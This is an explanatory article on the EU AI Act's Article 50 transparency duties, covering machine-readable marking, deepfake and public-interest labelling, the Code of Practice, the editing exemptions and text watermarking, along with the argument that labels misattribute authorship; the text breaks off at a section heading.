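# Mandatory labelling of AI-generated output under the EU AI Act, and the argument that it treats AI as an agent rather than a tool

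## The EU AI Act's transparency duties and the objection to them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without national laws to put it into effect. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules in Article 50 have required companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to make the output detectable as machine-made, and have required some of those who publish such output to tell their audience. Critics object that such a notice credits the system with work that belongs to the person who used it, as if a camera or a word processor were named as the author of the result. The strength of the objection depends largely on who has to disclose what, and to whom.

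### The four duties

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices, such as offering systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some AI for border control and AI inside products such as lifts and surgical robots. Most other software faces few duties or none. The European Commission, in *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), treats systems that pose "transparency risks" as a separate category, which Article 50 covers. The categories can overlap, so a high-risk system that also generates text must meet both sets of rules.

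Article 50 contains four separate duties:

- Paragraph 1: whoever makes an AI system for direct interaction with people, such as a chatbot, must ensure that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Paragraph 2: whoever makes a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated.
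- Paragraph 3: an organisation that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (software that infers feelings, or sorts people into groups, from bodily data such as faces) must inform the people exposed to it.
- Paragraph 4: an organisation that uses AI to produce a deepfake, or to produce text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated.

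The list paraphrases the text in force since July 2026, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). All four duties have exceptions for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Under paragraph 5, people must receive the information clearly and no later than when they first encounter the system or the content.

Paragraphs 1 and 3 concern people's encounters with a system and have little to do with who made a work. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that paragraph 1 applies only if the system holds a genuine two-way exchange directly with a human being, which excludes software that works in the background or communicates only with other machines. The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It depends on what a reasonably well-informed and observant person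 would notice, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Commission ties that person to the system's actual audience, so a product for children or older people will usually need a notice. Paragraph 3 requires notice that the system is in operation but not an explanation of its purpose, and it applies even when the analysis takes place afterwards.

The objection is about paragraphs 2 and 4, which both contain relevant exceptions. The marking duty in paragraph 2 does not apply to the extent that a system merely assists with standard editing. The duty in paragraph 4 to disclose public-interest text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. So the law already takes some account of what a human contributed, in different ways.

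### Provider, deployer and ordinary user

Every duty in Article 50 falls on a person or an organisation. None falls on an AI system.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply to providers. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT. Paragraphs 3 and 4 apply to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A newspaper that drafts articles with ChatGPT is a deployer.

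Much creative work falls close to the boundary of what counts as a "deployer". The European Commission gives the example of an advertising company, which is the deployer, while the designers and writers working under its instructions are not separate deployers. The company remains the deployer when it hires freelancers, as long as they operate the system on its behalf and under its control. A person working alone is a deployer if the activity regularly earns money or is otherwise part of a trade or profession. An illustrator who sells AI-assisted pictures is therefore a deployer, while someone who makes the same pictures for friends is an ordinary user with no duties under Article 50.

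Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity from the obligations of deployers, but it does not change the provider's obligations. The Commission therefore puts the exemption rather broadly when it describes private use as outside the scope of the Act. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a wedding speech does not have to tell the guests, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the text unless the editing exception applies. The marking duty in Article 50(2) does not depend on whether the customer is a professional.

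### Marks and labels

Article 50 requires both marks and labels, though public discussion often calls everything in it "labelling". Under paragraph 2, providers are responsible for marks, which are machine-readable signals in or attached to an output, such as a watermark or a signed record of how a file was made. Readers do not see these marks. Deployers are responsible under paragraph 4 for labels, which are notices that people can see or hear.

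The provider's mark and the deployer's label cannot replace each other. The European Commission holds that people must be able to perceive the disclosure of a deepfake without special tools or extra steps, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's embedded mark. Much marked output will never need a label, because it is neither a deepfake nor text on a matter of public interest. The difference matters for the objection because a label can mislead readers about who did the work as soon as they see it, while a mark can do so only if someone runs a detector and passes on the result.

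### What the duties are for

The Commission describes the purposes of the duties consistently across its publications. On its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it notes that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated content from human-created and authentic content. It lists the dangers as misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The duties are meant to help people make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust what they see, and to support trust in the information ecosystem.

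Recital 133 in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains the marking duty. It lists the same dangers and adds the need for new ways to trace where information comes from.

All of these purposes concern the person who receives the content or the public at large, and none concerns credit for creative work. This counts against reading Article 50 as a rule about authorship, but the objection could still hold, since a rule can have effects that its drafters did not intend. Critics can also point to Recital 133, which describes the aim as detecting that output comes from an AI system and not from a human, as though the two were alternatives. They argue that most output comes from a human using an AI system.

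### From the 2021 proposal to the present text

The Commission set out its first plans in a White Paper of February 2020 and published a full draft of the Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then disagreed on many points, including the law's scope and enforcement. They reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act passed in June 2024, according to an introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

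The transparency article in the 2021 draft, then numbered 52, already required notices for chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. It did not require providers to mark output, and it included no duty to label text. Negotiators added both duties while generative AI was becoming a mass product. The draft also used "user" for what the final text calls a "deployer", which is one reason older commentary can mislead.

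The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with Article 50 to apply two years later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, chiefly to simplify the Act and postpone the high-risk rules. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Article 50 began to apply six days later.

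The Omnibus moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It granted only one extension under Article 50, giving providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. This was to let them adapt without disrupting the market, according to recital 38 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August had no grace period, and the other three duties applied to everyone from that date. Nobody has to label content from before 2 August, though the Commission encourages deployers to do so where they can.

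### The Code and the Guidelines

Article 50 is short, and two further documents fill in the detail. Neither has the force of the Act.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) sets out practical measures for marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted it with input from hundreds of interested parties, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, and signatories may rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply by other means and, the Commission warns, may face more requests for information.

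Signing the code gives less certain protection than the Commission's phrase "legal certainty" suggests. According to Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, the rule that a company following a recognised standard is treated as obeying the law until someone shows otherwise. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act* (2026), likewise advises that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can expect easier dealings with the regulator but could still lose a case.

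The Guidelines are the Commission's reading of Article 50. After a first consultation in autumn 2025, the Commission published a draft on 8 May 2026 and the full text on 20 July. In July it approved only the content, although many accounts treat that as the date of adoption. The covering decision, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until all the language versions were ready and stated that the Guidelines would apply only from then.

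The European Commission has since formally adopted the Guidelines. Its page for them, last updated on 5 November 2026, offered 22 translations and described the text as adopted. On 2 December the newsletter writer Luiza Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, linked to a version in the Official Journal. Formal adoption therefore came between 20 July and 2 December, probably by early November, and companies may well have spent the first weeks of the new regime working from an approved but unadopted text. This probably made little practical difference, because the Guidelines are not binding in either form and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what Article 50 means. Even so, the law firm William Fry, in *Part 1*, expects national authorities to follow the Guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure.

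### Enforcement, fines and reach

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, handle most enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different tasks) when the same company or corporate group provides both the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

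The AI Office's role covers the best-known chatbots, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply both the model and the product. The European Commission calls the role limited, which must be right by number of systems. The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for outside deployers. If a newspaper publishes unlabelled AI text written with ChatGPT, the authority in its own country handles the case, while the AI Office would handle a failure by OpenAI to mark that text.

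A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion can be fined up to 300 million. Jarovsky points out that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so one with a turnover of 20 million euros can be fined at most 600,000. These maximums are well below the 35 million euros or 7% that the Act sets for banned practices.

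The duties also apply to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI, but not systems that fall under Article 50.

Authorities had done little enforcement by early December 2026. They had held their powers only since 2 August, and the marking duty had covered older systems for just a few days. No fine or formal case under Article 50 appears to have become public. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, which suggests that some countries were not ready. In Poland, an AI office under the Ministry of Digital Affairs began work on 28 October, as the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect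 companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and fine them. According to the same report, common EU technical standards for marking were still in preparation. Some companies acted before the standards were ready. Anthropic, for example, explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

### The objection

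Just before the duties took effect, Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, summed up their core idea as the public's right to learn that "a machine made it" whenever synthetic material looks authentic. Critics dispute the quoted phrase, arguing that a person who chose the subject, gave the instructions and decided what to keep has made the work, with the system as the instrument. According to this misattribution argument, labelling the result AI-generated credits the instrument with creative agency, the role in making a work that earns someone credit as its maker.

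The word "agent" has two meanings in this debate. In the older sense, an agent is someone or something that acts and can be credited or blamed for it. In the software industry, an AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps with limited human direction. The Act does not mention AI agents by name, and its definition of an AI system refers only to "varying levels of autonomy", but Ropes & Gray note that the Guidelines bring AI agents into scope. A program that plans and books a whole trip from one sentence of instruction is clearly an agent in the software sense, and Article 50 applies to its provider whether or not the program could deserve credit for the itinerary.

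## What providers must mark and make detectable

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the outputs in a "machine-readable format" and make them detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The main exceptions are for standard editing and for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input.

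### The wording of the duty

Only some of what a system produces counts as "output" in this sense. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat the four types of content as a complete list but interpret them broadly, to include three-dimensional images and virtual reality. If a program plans and books a trip, its provider must ensure that the written itinerary carries a mark, but the web requests that make the bookings and the program's intermediate reasoning steps need none. The duty doesn't cover source code, even if it contains comments in plain English, because its purpose is to run on a computer. It also doesn't cover single words, captions, messages that only other machines receive, or playlists, which arrange existing songs without creating anything. When a film studio uses AI at several stages of production,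 only the final result needs a mark.

A mark is "machine-readable" if software can find and extract it without human help. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) read Article 50(2) as requiring a human-readable mark as well. The European Commission has since taken the narrower view that Article 50(2) does not require visible marks, though providers may add them, mainly to help customers who have to label deepfakes.

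Providers have a separate duty to make the marks detectable, so a provider that marks every output but offers no way to find the marks has not complied. People who may encounter the content need access to a detector that gives human-readable results. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content, but nobody perceives a hidden mark on first exposure. The European Commission therefore treats first exposure as the moment when a person who wants to check the content opens the detector. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "first exposure", but a literal reading would require a visible notice on every output.

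The phrase "artificially generated or manipulated" covers both pictures made from a prompt and photographs altered by an AI system. Material that mixes human and machine work also counts as synthetic. If a photographer uses AI to add a crowd of protesters to a picture of an empty square, the result falls under the same duty as a square generated from a one-line prompt. Critics of the duty are right that the category does not depend on how much of the content came from AI.

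The European Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective limit, so a small firm cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse. But no provider has to use a technique that is still experimental or not yet available. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, which may lag behind the newest research, and providers must update their methods as that practice changes. Schmitt and colleagues had objected that it was unclear who decides what is feasible, and by what standard. The Guidelines partly supply a standard, but the authorities and, ultimately, the courts still decide particular cases.

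### Two layers for files, one for loose text

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) uses "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply, and "encouraged" or "may" for voluntary ones. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title, even the mandatory measures add no obligations beyond those in the Act.

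Images, audio, video and text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document, need two layers of marking. The first is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that identifies the content as AI-generated or manipulated. It includes a digital signature and a time stamp so that later tampering can be detected. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Social networks often strip metadata from images to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). A watermark can survive that, but only someone with the right detector can find it.

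The Code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, such as a chat reply, because there is no file to carry metadata. The watermark is required only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Below that length, current methods often cannot achieve basic reliability, though Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall. A short chat reply can therefore be unmarked, but the same text exported as a PDF would still need signed metadata.

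One layer is also enough for some physical products, such as a car's navigation system, if safeguards stop the output from leaving the product. In future, a signatory may replace the whole scheme with a different technique if it can prove that the replacement performs at least as well. Providers may keep logs of their output, or fingerprints (condensed descriptions that let software recognise the content later), but these can only supplement the marks.

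The duty applies to the provider of a finished system, such as an app or a website, and many providers build on a model that another company developed. The Code encourages model developers to build the watermark into the model, so that every product using the model produces marked output. A company that sells a writing app can then rely on the model developer's watermark and detector, but it remains responsible if they are inadequate. Because marking in the model is voluntary, some small companies will have to buy or build their own solution.

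### Testing the four requirements

The Commission has defined the four quality requirements that Article 50(2) leaves undefined, and Commitment 3 of the Code sets a form of assessment for each.

| Requirement | Meaning | What signatories must do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can obtain a detection result and understand it | Assess the detector from the user's side; there is no numerical measure |
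| Reliable | The detector tells the system's output from other content when nobody has altered it | Measure error rates on samples of varied length, size and subject, including content from other sources |
| Robust | Detection still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks | Repeat the measurements after changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots and paraphrase, and after attempts to remove or tamper with the mark |
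| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | Use open standards for metadata now; adopt a common solution for watermark detection by 2 February 2027 |

Signatories have to meet the requirements with their techniques combined, so strong metadata can make up for a weaker watermark in an image file. They must test these techniques before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards.

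Robustness includes protection against forgery as well as removal. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, distinguishes attackers who erase the watermark to pass off machine text as human from those who copy it onto text that the system never produced. The second kind of attack could make a person's own writing appear to come from a machine.

Interoperability is the least developed of the four. Someone who finds a suspicious picture may currently have to try one company's detector after another. The Code offers three main ways to avoid this: a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector, an openly readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, or a detector that several providers run together. A signatory may also choose another solution that works about as well.

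The Code makes reliability and robustness measurable but sets no numerical threshold for either. Signatories must show "low error rates", but two companies whose detectors wrongly flag 0.1% and 2% of human texts could both call their rates low. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, subject to review by the authorities.

Schmitt and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. They looked for international standards that a provider could follow and found only related ones, such as standards on how an organisation manages its AI or how to assess bias. None specified how to design, embed or verify a mark for a particular kind of output. They also pointed out that a model trained on watermarked synthetic data may learn the watermark as though it were part of the subject. The Commission's exclusion of material that no human sees may cover some of this data, but probably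 not datasets that people inspect. The Code published since then lists the techniques and the kinds of test, but thresholds and standards for watermarks are still missing.

Souverain compared the main families of text watermark with the Act's four criteria and concluded that none yet satisfied them all. This does not show that compliance is impossible, because the law requires only what is feasible. Souverain also left interoperability out of the detailed comparison for lack of evidence, and interpreted "effective" as preserving the quality of the text, which differs from the Commission's later definition. Still, the finding is a concern for free-form text, where no second layer can compensate for a weak watermark.

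### Who can check for a mark

Signatories must offer a detector free of charge, as a public specification, software or an online service. If the general public may see the content, they must also have access to the detector. If the service is expensive to run, a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for bulk requests. It may never charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations.

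The Code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text. Because these are less reliable and may give misleading results, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, largely the same groups that always have free access. Bontcheva and colleagues intend the restriction to last only until better methods become standard. It protects writers from accusations by amateurs, but it fits poorly with a duty meant to let people check the content they are exposed to. It may also let a university test an essay with a detector that the student who wrote it cannot use.

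The result of a check must be easy to understand and must show, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. The person who ran the check can download a signed copy. Providers may, but need not, also show what proportion of a work their system generated or altered, and where. Forensic detection, which looks for natural traces of AI generation when no mark remains, is also optional. The drafters judged it too immature to satisfy the law.

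Checking a document can require uploading it to the company whose system may have produced it. The Code therefore requires providers to delete the content immediately after the check and to use it for nothing else, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. It encourages methods that send only a derivative of the document, from which nobody can recover the meaning. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds old marks, and a provider that shuts down without a replacement must give the detector to the authorities.

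### Removal of marks and open-source systems

If a user uploads a picture that already carries metadata marks, signatories to the Code must make best efforts to preserve them when their system alters the picture. Their terms of use or documentation must forbid customers from deliberately removing or tampering with metadata marks, except for legitimate reasons such as security audits and research. An ordinary user who strips the metadata from a picture will usually breach a contract rather than the Act. Signatories also may not sell or advertise tools for defeating the marks. Online platforms have no duty under Article 50(2) to keep metadata, although the Code encourages signatories that run them to do so.

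Open-source systems must carry marks too, but according to the European Commission, Article 50 does not cover a developer who publishes only a component, such as a model without the rest of a working system. The duty then falls on whoever turns the component into a system and offers it under their own name. The Code relaxes two requirements for open systems and for software that runs on the user's own computer. Open-source signatories' licences do not have to prohibit removing the marks, but their documentation must advise against it. Providers also need not keep a signing key secure where local use makes that impossible. A skilled hobbyist can probably disable the marking in an open system, and the Code provides no practical way to prevent this.

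### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of the 266, 103 signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 signed both. Those that signed the marking section include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which provide many of the best-known chatbots, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models.

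Amazon, Apple, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the November list. Their absence does not prove that they refused to sign, and the Act applies to them anyway if they offer generative systems in the EU. The European Commission expects companies outside the Code to compare their own measures with it and explain the differences, so the Code is the practical benchmark for them too. The Commission warns on its page about the Code that authorities in different countries will then assess those measures individually.

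Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) had adequate deepfake labelling. These figures don't show how many providers comply now. They are consistent with the conflict of interest that the researchers describe, in which providers want to offer their customers images with no sign of AI.

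### From generation to a reader's check

Suppose an illustrator rewrites a prompt for an image generator twenty times and keeps one picture of a harbour. The generator embeds a watermark in the pixels and attaches signed metadata to the file. The illustrator posts the picture on a social network, which strips the metadata. A reader who doubts the picture saves a copy and uploads it to the provider's public detector, perhaps after trying two others. The detector finds the watermark and reports that the provider's system generated or manipulated the picture. It would report the same if the illustrator had typed "harbour" once and taken the first result.

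The illustrator then asks a chatbot for a 500-word history of the harbour. That is roughly 670 tokens, well over the threshold, so the text carries a watermark. The illustrator copies the text from the chat window into a blog, so it lacks the signed metadata that exporting it to a Word file would have added. A reader may not have access to the text detector, but a fact-checker who does could run the test and share the result.

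The test's result depends on how the illustrator changed the text after it was generated. Schmitt and colleagues note that text watermarks are fragile under the editing, paraphrasing and summarising that newsrooms do every day, so thorough rewriting may erase the signal. Human work therefore affects the mark only if it changes the wording. If an illustrator chose the subject and checked every date against the port's archives but left the sentences alone, the text would still be fully marked.

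### What the mark records

A mark has to contain very little information. Signed metadata must identify the content as AI-generated or manipulated and include a signature and, where the system has a clock, a time stamp. The watermark only has to be present and need not carry a message. Naming the system and its provider is optional, as is detailing what the system changed, although the signature lets a checker verify which provider the metadata came from.

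This minimum leaves out the human's part, including the prompts, the rejected drafts, the later edits and the user's name. Some of these omissions are deliberate. The European Commission says the marking duty concerns how the content came about and "not … who created the content", and concludes on data protection grounds that providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. Bontcheva and colleagues state that optional logging creates no general commitment to keep prompts, which would often be the best evidence of what the user contributed. A fuller record of the user's work would therefore reduce privacy.

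Critics can point to an existing practice, reported by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which the "creator" or "contributor" field of the IPTC standard for image metadata holds the name of the AI tool, where a reader would expect a person's name. The Code does not require this. A bare statement that content is AI-generated is closer to the camera model recorded in a digital photo's metadata, which identifies the equipment and leaves authorship open. The comparison is imperfect, because "AI-generated" also describes how the picture was made, and a reader who sees only that label could easily assume that nobody did much to make it.

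## Where the law separates editing from generating

The Act comes closest to recognising AI as a tool in its exemptions from the marking duty. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* lifts the duty "to the extent" that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing". It also exempts systems that do not substantially change their input or its meaning.

*Recital 133* justifies these exceptions as a matter of proportionality and does not mention who deserves credit for an edited text. It refers to systems that "primarily" perform an assistive function, and on that wording a general chatbot, which mostly generates text, might never qualify. The article itself exempts systems "to the extent" that they perform such a function. The Commission follows the article, so a chatbot's provider must mark a story the chatbot writes but need not mark a letter it only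 corrects.

### The two tests

The Act does not define an assistive function. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May noted this gap and suggested that the term could mean correcting the grammar of human-written text. The Commission's Guidelines are broader and define standard editing as preparing "existing content" for publication or distribution without generating anything new, by removing obvious errors or bringing the content into line with layout, accessibility or professional conventions. A change goes beyond standard editing if it is material and affects the content's "meaning, style or intent".

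The second exception depends on whether the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning. The relevant factors include the format, the type of media and, again, changes that affect meaning, style or intent. The Commission says this needs case-by-case assessment.

The tests overlap so much that the Commission gives a single list of examples for both. The second test still covers some cases that the first doesn't, because it doesn't require an editing purpose. For example, a transcript of a conversation is hardly an edited version of it, but it keeps what the speakers said.

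Read literally, the second exception covers only input from a "deployer", which would exclude private users. The Commission does not seem to read it that way, since its examples of exempt technologies include those that help people with disabilities to communicate, and many of the people who rely on them are private individuals.

### The examples, and what changed in July

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published in May, used almost the same tests but reached different results on several common tasks.

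| What the system does | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar and spelling | Exempt | Exempt |
| Polishes style | Not listed | Exempt if minor, with substance, meaning, style and messaging unchanged |
| Translates text | Mark | Exempt |
| Transcribes a conversation | Not listed | Exempt |
| Summarises text | Mark | Mark |
| Paraphrases or rewrites text | Not listed | Mark if the changes go beyond grammar and minor style |
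| Blurs faces or colours a black-and-white picture | Mark | Exempt |
| Adds or removes objects in a picture | Mark | Mark if this changes the picture's meaning and substance |

The most important change for text concerns translation. The law firm Covington reported that AI translations would need marking, which was correct at the time but is now out of date. BSA, a software industry association, argued in a joint industry paper that neither translations nor summaries should automatically trigger marking. The Commission changed its position only on translations, and the Guidelines don't explain why summaries are treated differently.

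The July text also gives more detail on output that is exempt whatever the system did to the input. The May draft had only a two-word entry for source code. The final version adds configuration files and software libraries, and exempts comments only where they form "an integral part" of the code. A commentary on the legal site Conventus Law had already argued from the draft that a README file (the guide that comes with a program) or a separate explanation from the same tool would be ordinary text and need a mark. The Commission has not mentioned README files, but "integral part" suggests the same answer.

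Unlike the draft, the July text also gives examples of very short outputs, such as button labels. This exclusion is much narrower than the Code's 200-token threshold. An 80-word email falls below the threshold, but the legal duty still covers it unless an exception applies.

Closed industrial and business uses are exempt under three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design or internal documentation.
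- Only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it.
- Nobody intends to share it outside the company, and safeguards such as access controls prevent foreseeable misuse.

In July the Commission added that this exemption does not cover public and consumer-facing systems. A company is therefore not exempt from marking just because its staff use an ordinary public chatbot for internal work.

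### Six cases

If a tenant types a letter to a landlord and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the provider does not have to mark the result, because spellchecking is on the Commission's list and the system has added nothing. The same would apply if the tenant had copied the letter from a friend.

The tenant then has the letter translated from Polish into German. The translation needs no mark either, although the system chose every German word, because a faithful translation keeps the meaning of the input. The Commission lists translations without requiring them to be faithful, but a version that dropped the tenant's main complaint or added a legal threat would probably fail the general tests. Providers can still mark exempt translations, and Anthropic does, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

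If an engineer writes a 30-page report alone and asks the chatbot to cut it to one page, the summary needs a mark. The Commission lists summaries as a semantic change, presumably because the system decides what to leave out and what to emphasise, which may give readers a different impression of the report. This is odd compared with the translation, since a summary may reuse many of the author's phrases and a translation can reuse almost none. If the system only copied out five of the report's sentences, the provider could argue that it had reproduced existing content, which is outside the duty, but the Commission doesn't distinguish such summaries from others. The industrial exemption might cover a technical summary that a closed company system makes for a few colleagues.

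The hardest of the six is a paragraph rewritten for tone. Minor stylistic polishing is exempt only if it does not change the style, which seems to cover little more than replacing a clumsy phrase or two. The wording is also inconsistent. Under the general test, a material change that affects meaning, style *or* intent requires marking, but the example of rewriting that needs a mark refers to changes in "style, structure and meaning". Making a stiff paragraph friendlier changes its style but may leave its structure and meaning alone. The general test should probably prevail, since the example is there to illustrate it. A rewrite for tone would then normally need a mark, because the user asked for a noticeable change of style. A provider could still reasonably argue the opposite until a court decides the point.

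If a student gives the system a half-page outline and receives a 1,500-word essay, the essay must be marked as AI-generated, because the system has added new content in the form of sentences, transitions and probably examples. A student whose outline already contained every claim and piece of evidence could argue that the meaning had not changed. The Commission's list gives this argument some support, since it exempts AI-generated content that "only transforms authentic human input" through communication aids for people with disabilities. Some of these aids build a full sentence from a few words the user selects, which resemble a very small outline. But the Commission confines the example to assistive technologies, and an essay several times as long as its outline will nearly always contain something the student did not put there.

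In the last example, a writer steers a story through forty prompts, rejecting plot turns, changing the narrator and asking for one scene nine times. The story needs a mark because the Commission treats producing material from a human prompt as generation, in contrast to altering existing content. This rules out the argument that the forty prompts are the input and that the system has been faithful to them. Writing the opening page unaided and pasting it in would not remove the duty, because mixed material also counts as synthetic. If the writer then asks for a spelling check of the whole manuscript, that step is exempt by itself, but the earlier passages needed marks when the system produced them.

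### Why the person's effort does not count

In all six cases the answer depends on what the system did to the input. The time spent on the tenant's letter doesn't affect its exemption, and the story needs a mark regardless of how many prompts the writer used. The input need not come from a person, because the Commission says the content that a system alters may be "synthetic or not". The communication aids are the only example on the exempt list that mentions human input.

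The distinction depends mainly on whether the output still says or shows what the input did, with style as an additional and less certain limit. It does not depend on how much the machine contributed. A system that colours an old photograph invents every colour in it, yet the photograph needs no mark. This test suits a rule against deception, because readers of a faithful translation learn what the author wrote, while a summary gives them what a system selected from it.

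But the strictness about meaning leaves a gap. If one company's system writes an article and another company's system translates it, the second company has no duty to mark the translation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that translated text may carry no detectable mark, so the first company's watermark may not survive either. An article that no human wrote could then circulate unmarked without either company breaking the rules.

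The main advantage of such a test is that a provider can apply it. When the system generates output, it has both the input and the output, and software can compare them. The system has no access to the writer's reasons for rejecting a plot turn, or to the hours spent thinking between prompts. A test based on human contribution would require the provider to collect evidence about the user and grade it for millions of conversations a day. The Commission wants providers to avoid collecting such evidence when marking output. Users could also game the test easily, because someone who typed "try again" forty times would have as many prompts as someone who made forty careful decisions.

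The exemption is hard to apply automatically. Counting changed words works for a spelling check, but it gives the wrong answer for a translation, where every word changes and the exemption still applies. Two editors could disagree on whether a rewrite has materially changed a paragraph's style or intent. A provider that wants to be safe will therefore mark more than the law requires. If the watermark is built into the model, the provider may have no choice, because a watermark at that level cannot distinguish a full draft from a comma, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). The exceptions free the provider from a duty but give the user no right to unmarked output, so legally exempt text may still carry a mark.

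For critics of the marking duty, the forty-prompt story is the best evidence in the Guidelines. The Commission treats AI as an assistant when it corrects, converts or translates finished content. When the user contributes only instructions, choices and rejections, none of it counts, and the output has the same legal status as if it came from a single careless prompt. Many people work with AI this way. Elsewhere, the law does take human contributions into account. Human review can remove the need for a visible label under Article 50(4), and copyright depends on a person's creative choices.

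But the objection wrongly treats an exemption as a finding that the person made the work. A tenant who spell-checks a letter copied from a friend gets the exemption without having written a word of it. Similarly, the mark on the story records that a system produced the sentences, however well the writer directed it. The critics' stronger complaint is that the Act puts careful and careless writers in the same category, so a reader who knows only the category cannot tell which kind wrote the prompts.

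## How a text watermark works and what a detection shows

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that only the holder of a secret key can test for. The best-documented method is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in enough detail to work out what a detector can measure.

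There are two other ways to identify machine text. A company could store everything its model writes and search the archive for a match, but that would mean keeping every customer's conversations. Alternatively, software such as Pangram looks for habits of style that are common in AI writing. It needs no help from the model's developer, but it has no hidden signal to detect. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew its own tool of this kind in 2023 because of low accuracy. Much of the public distrust of "AI detectors" comes from these style-based tools and doesn't automatically apply to watermarks.

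### How SynthID-Text picks a word

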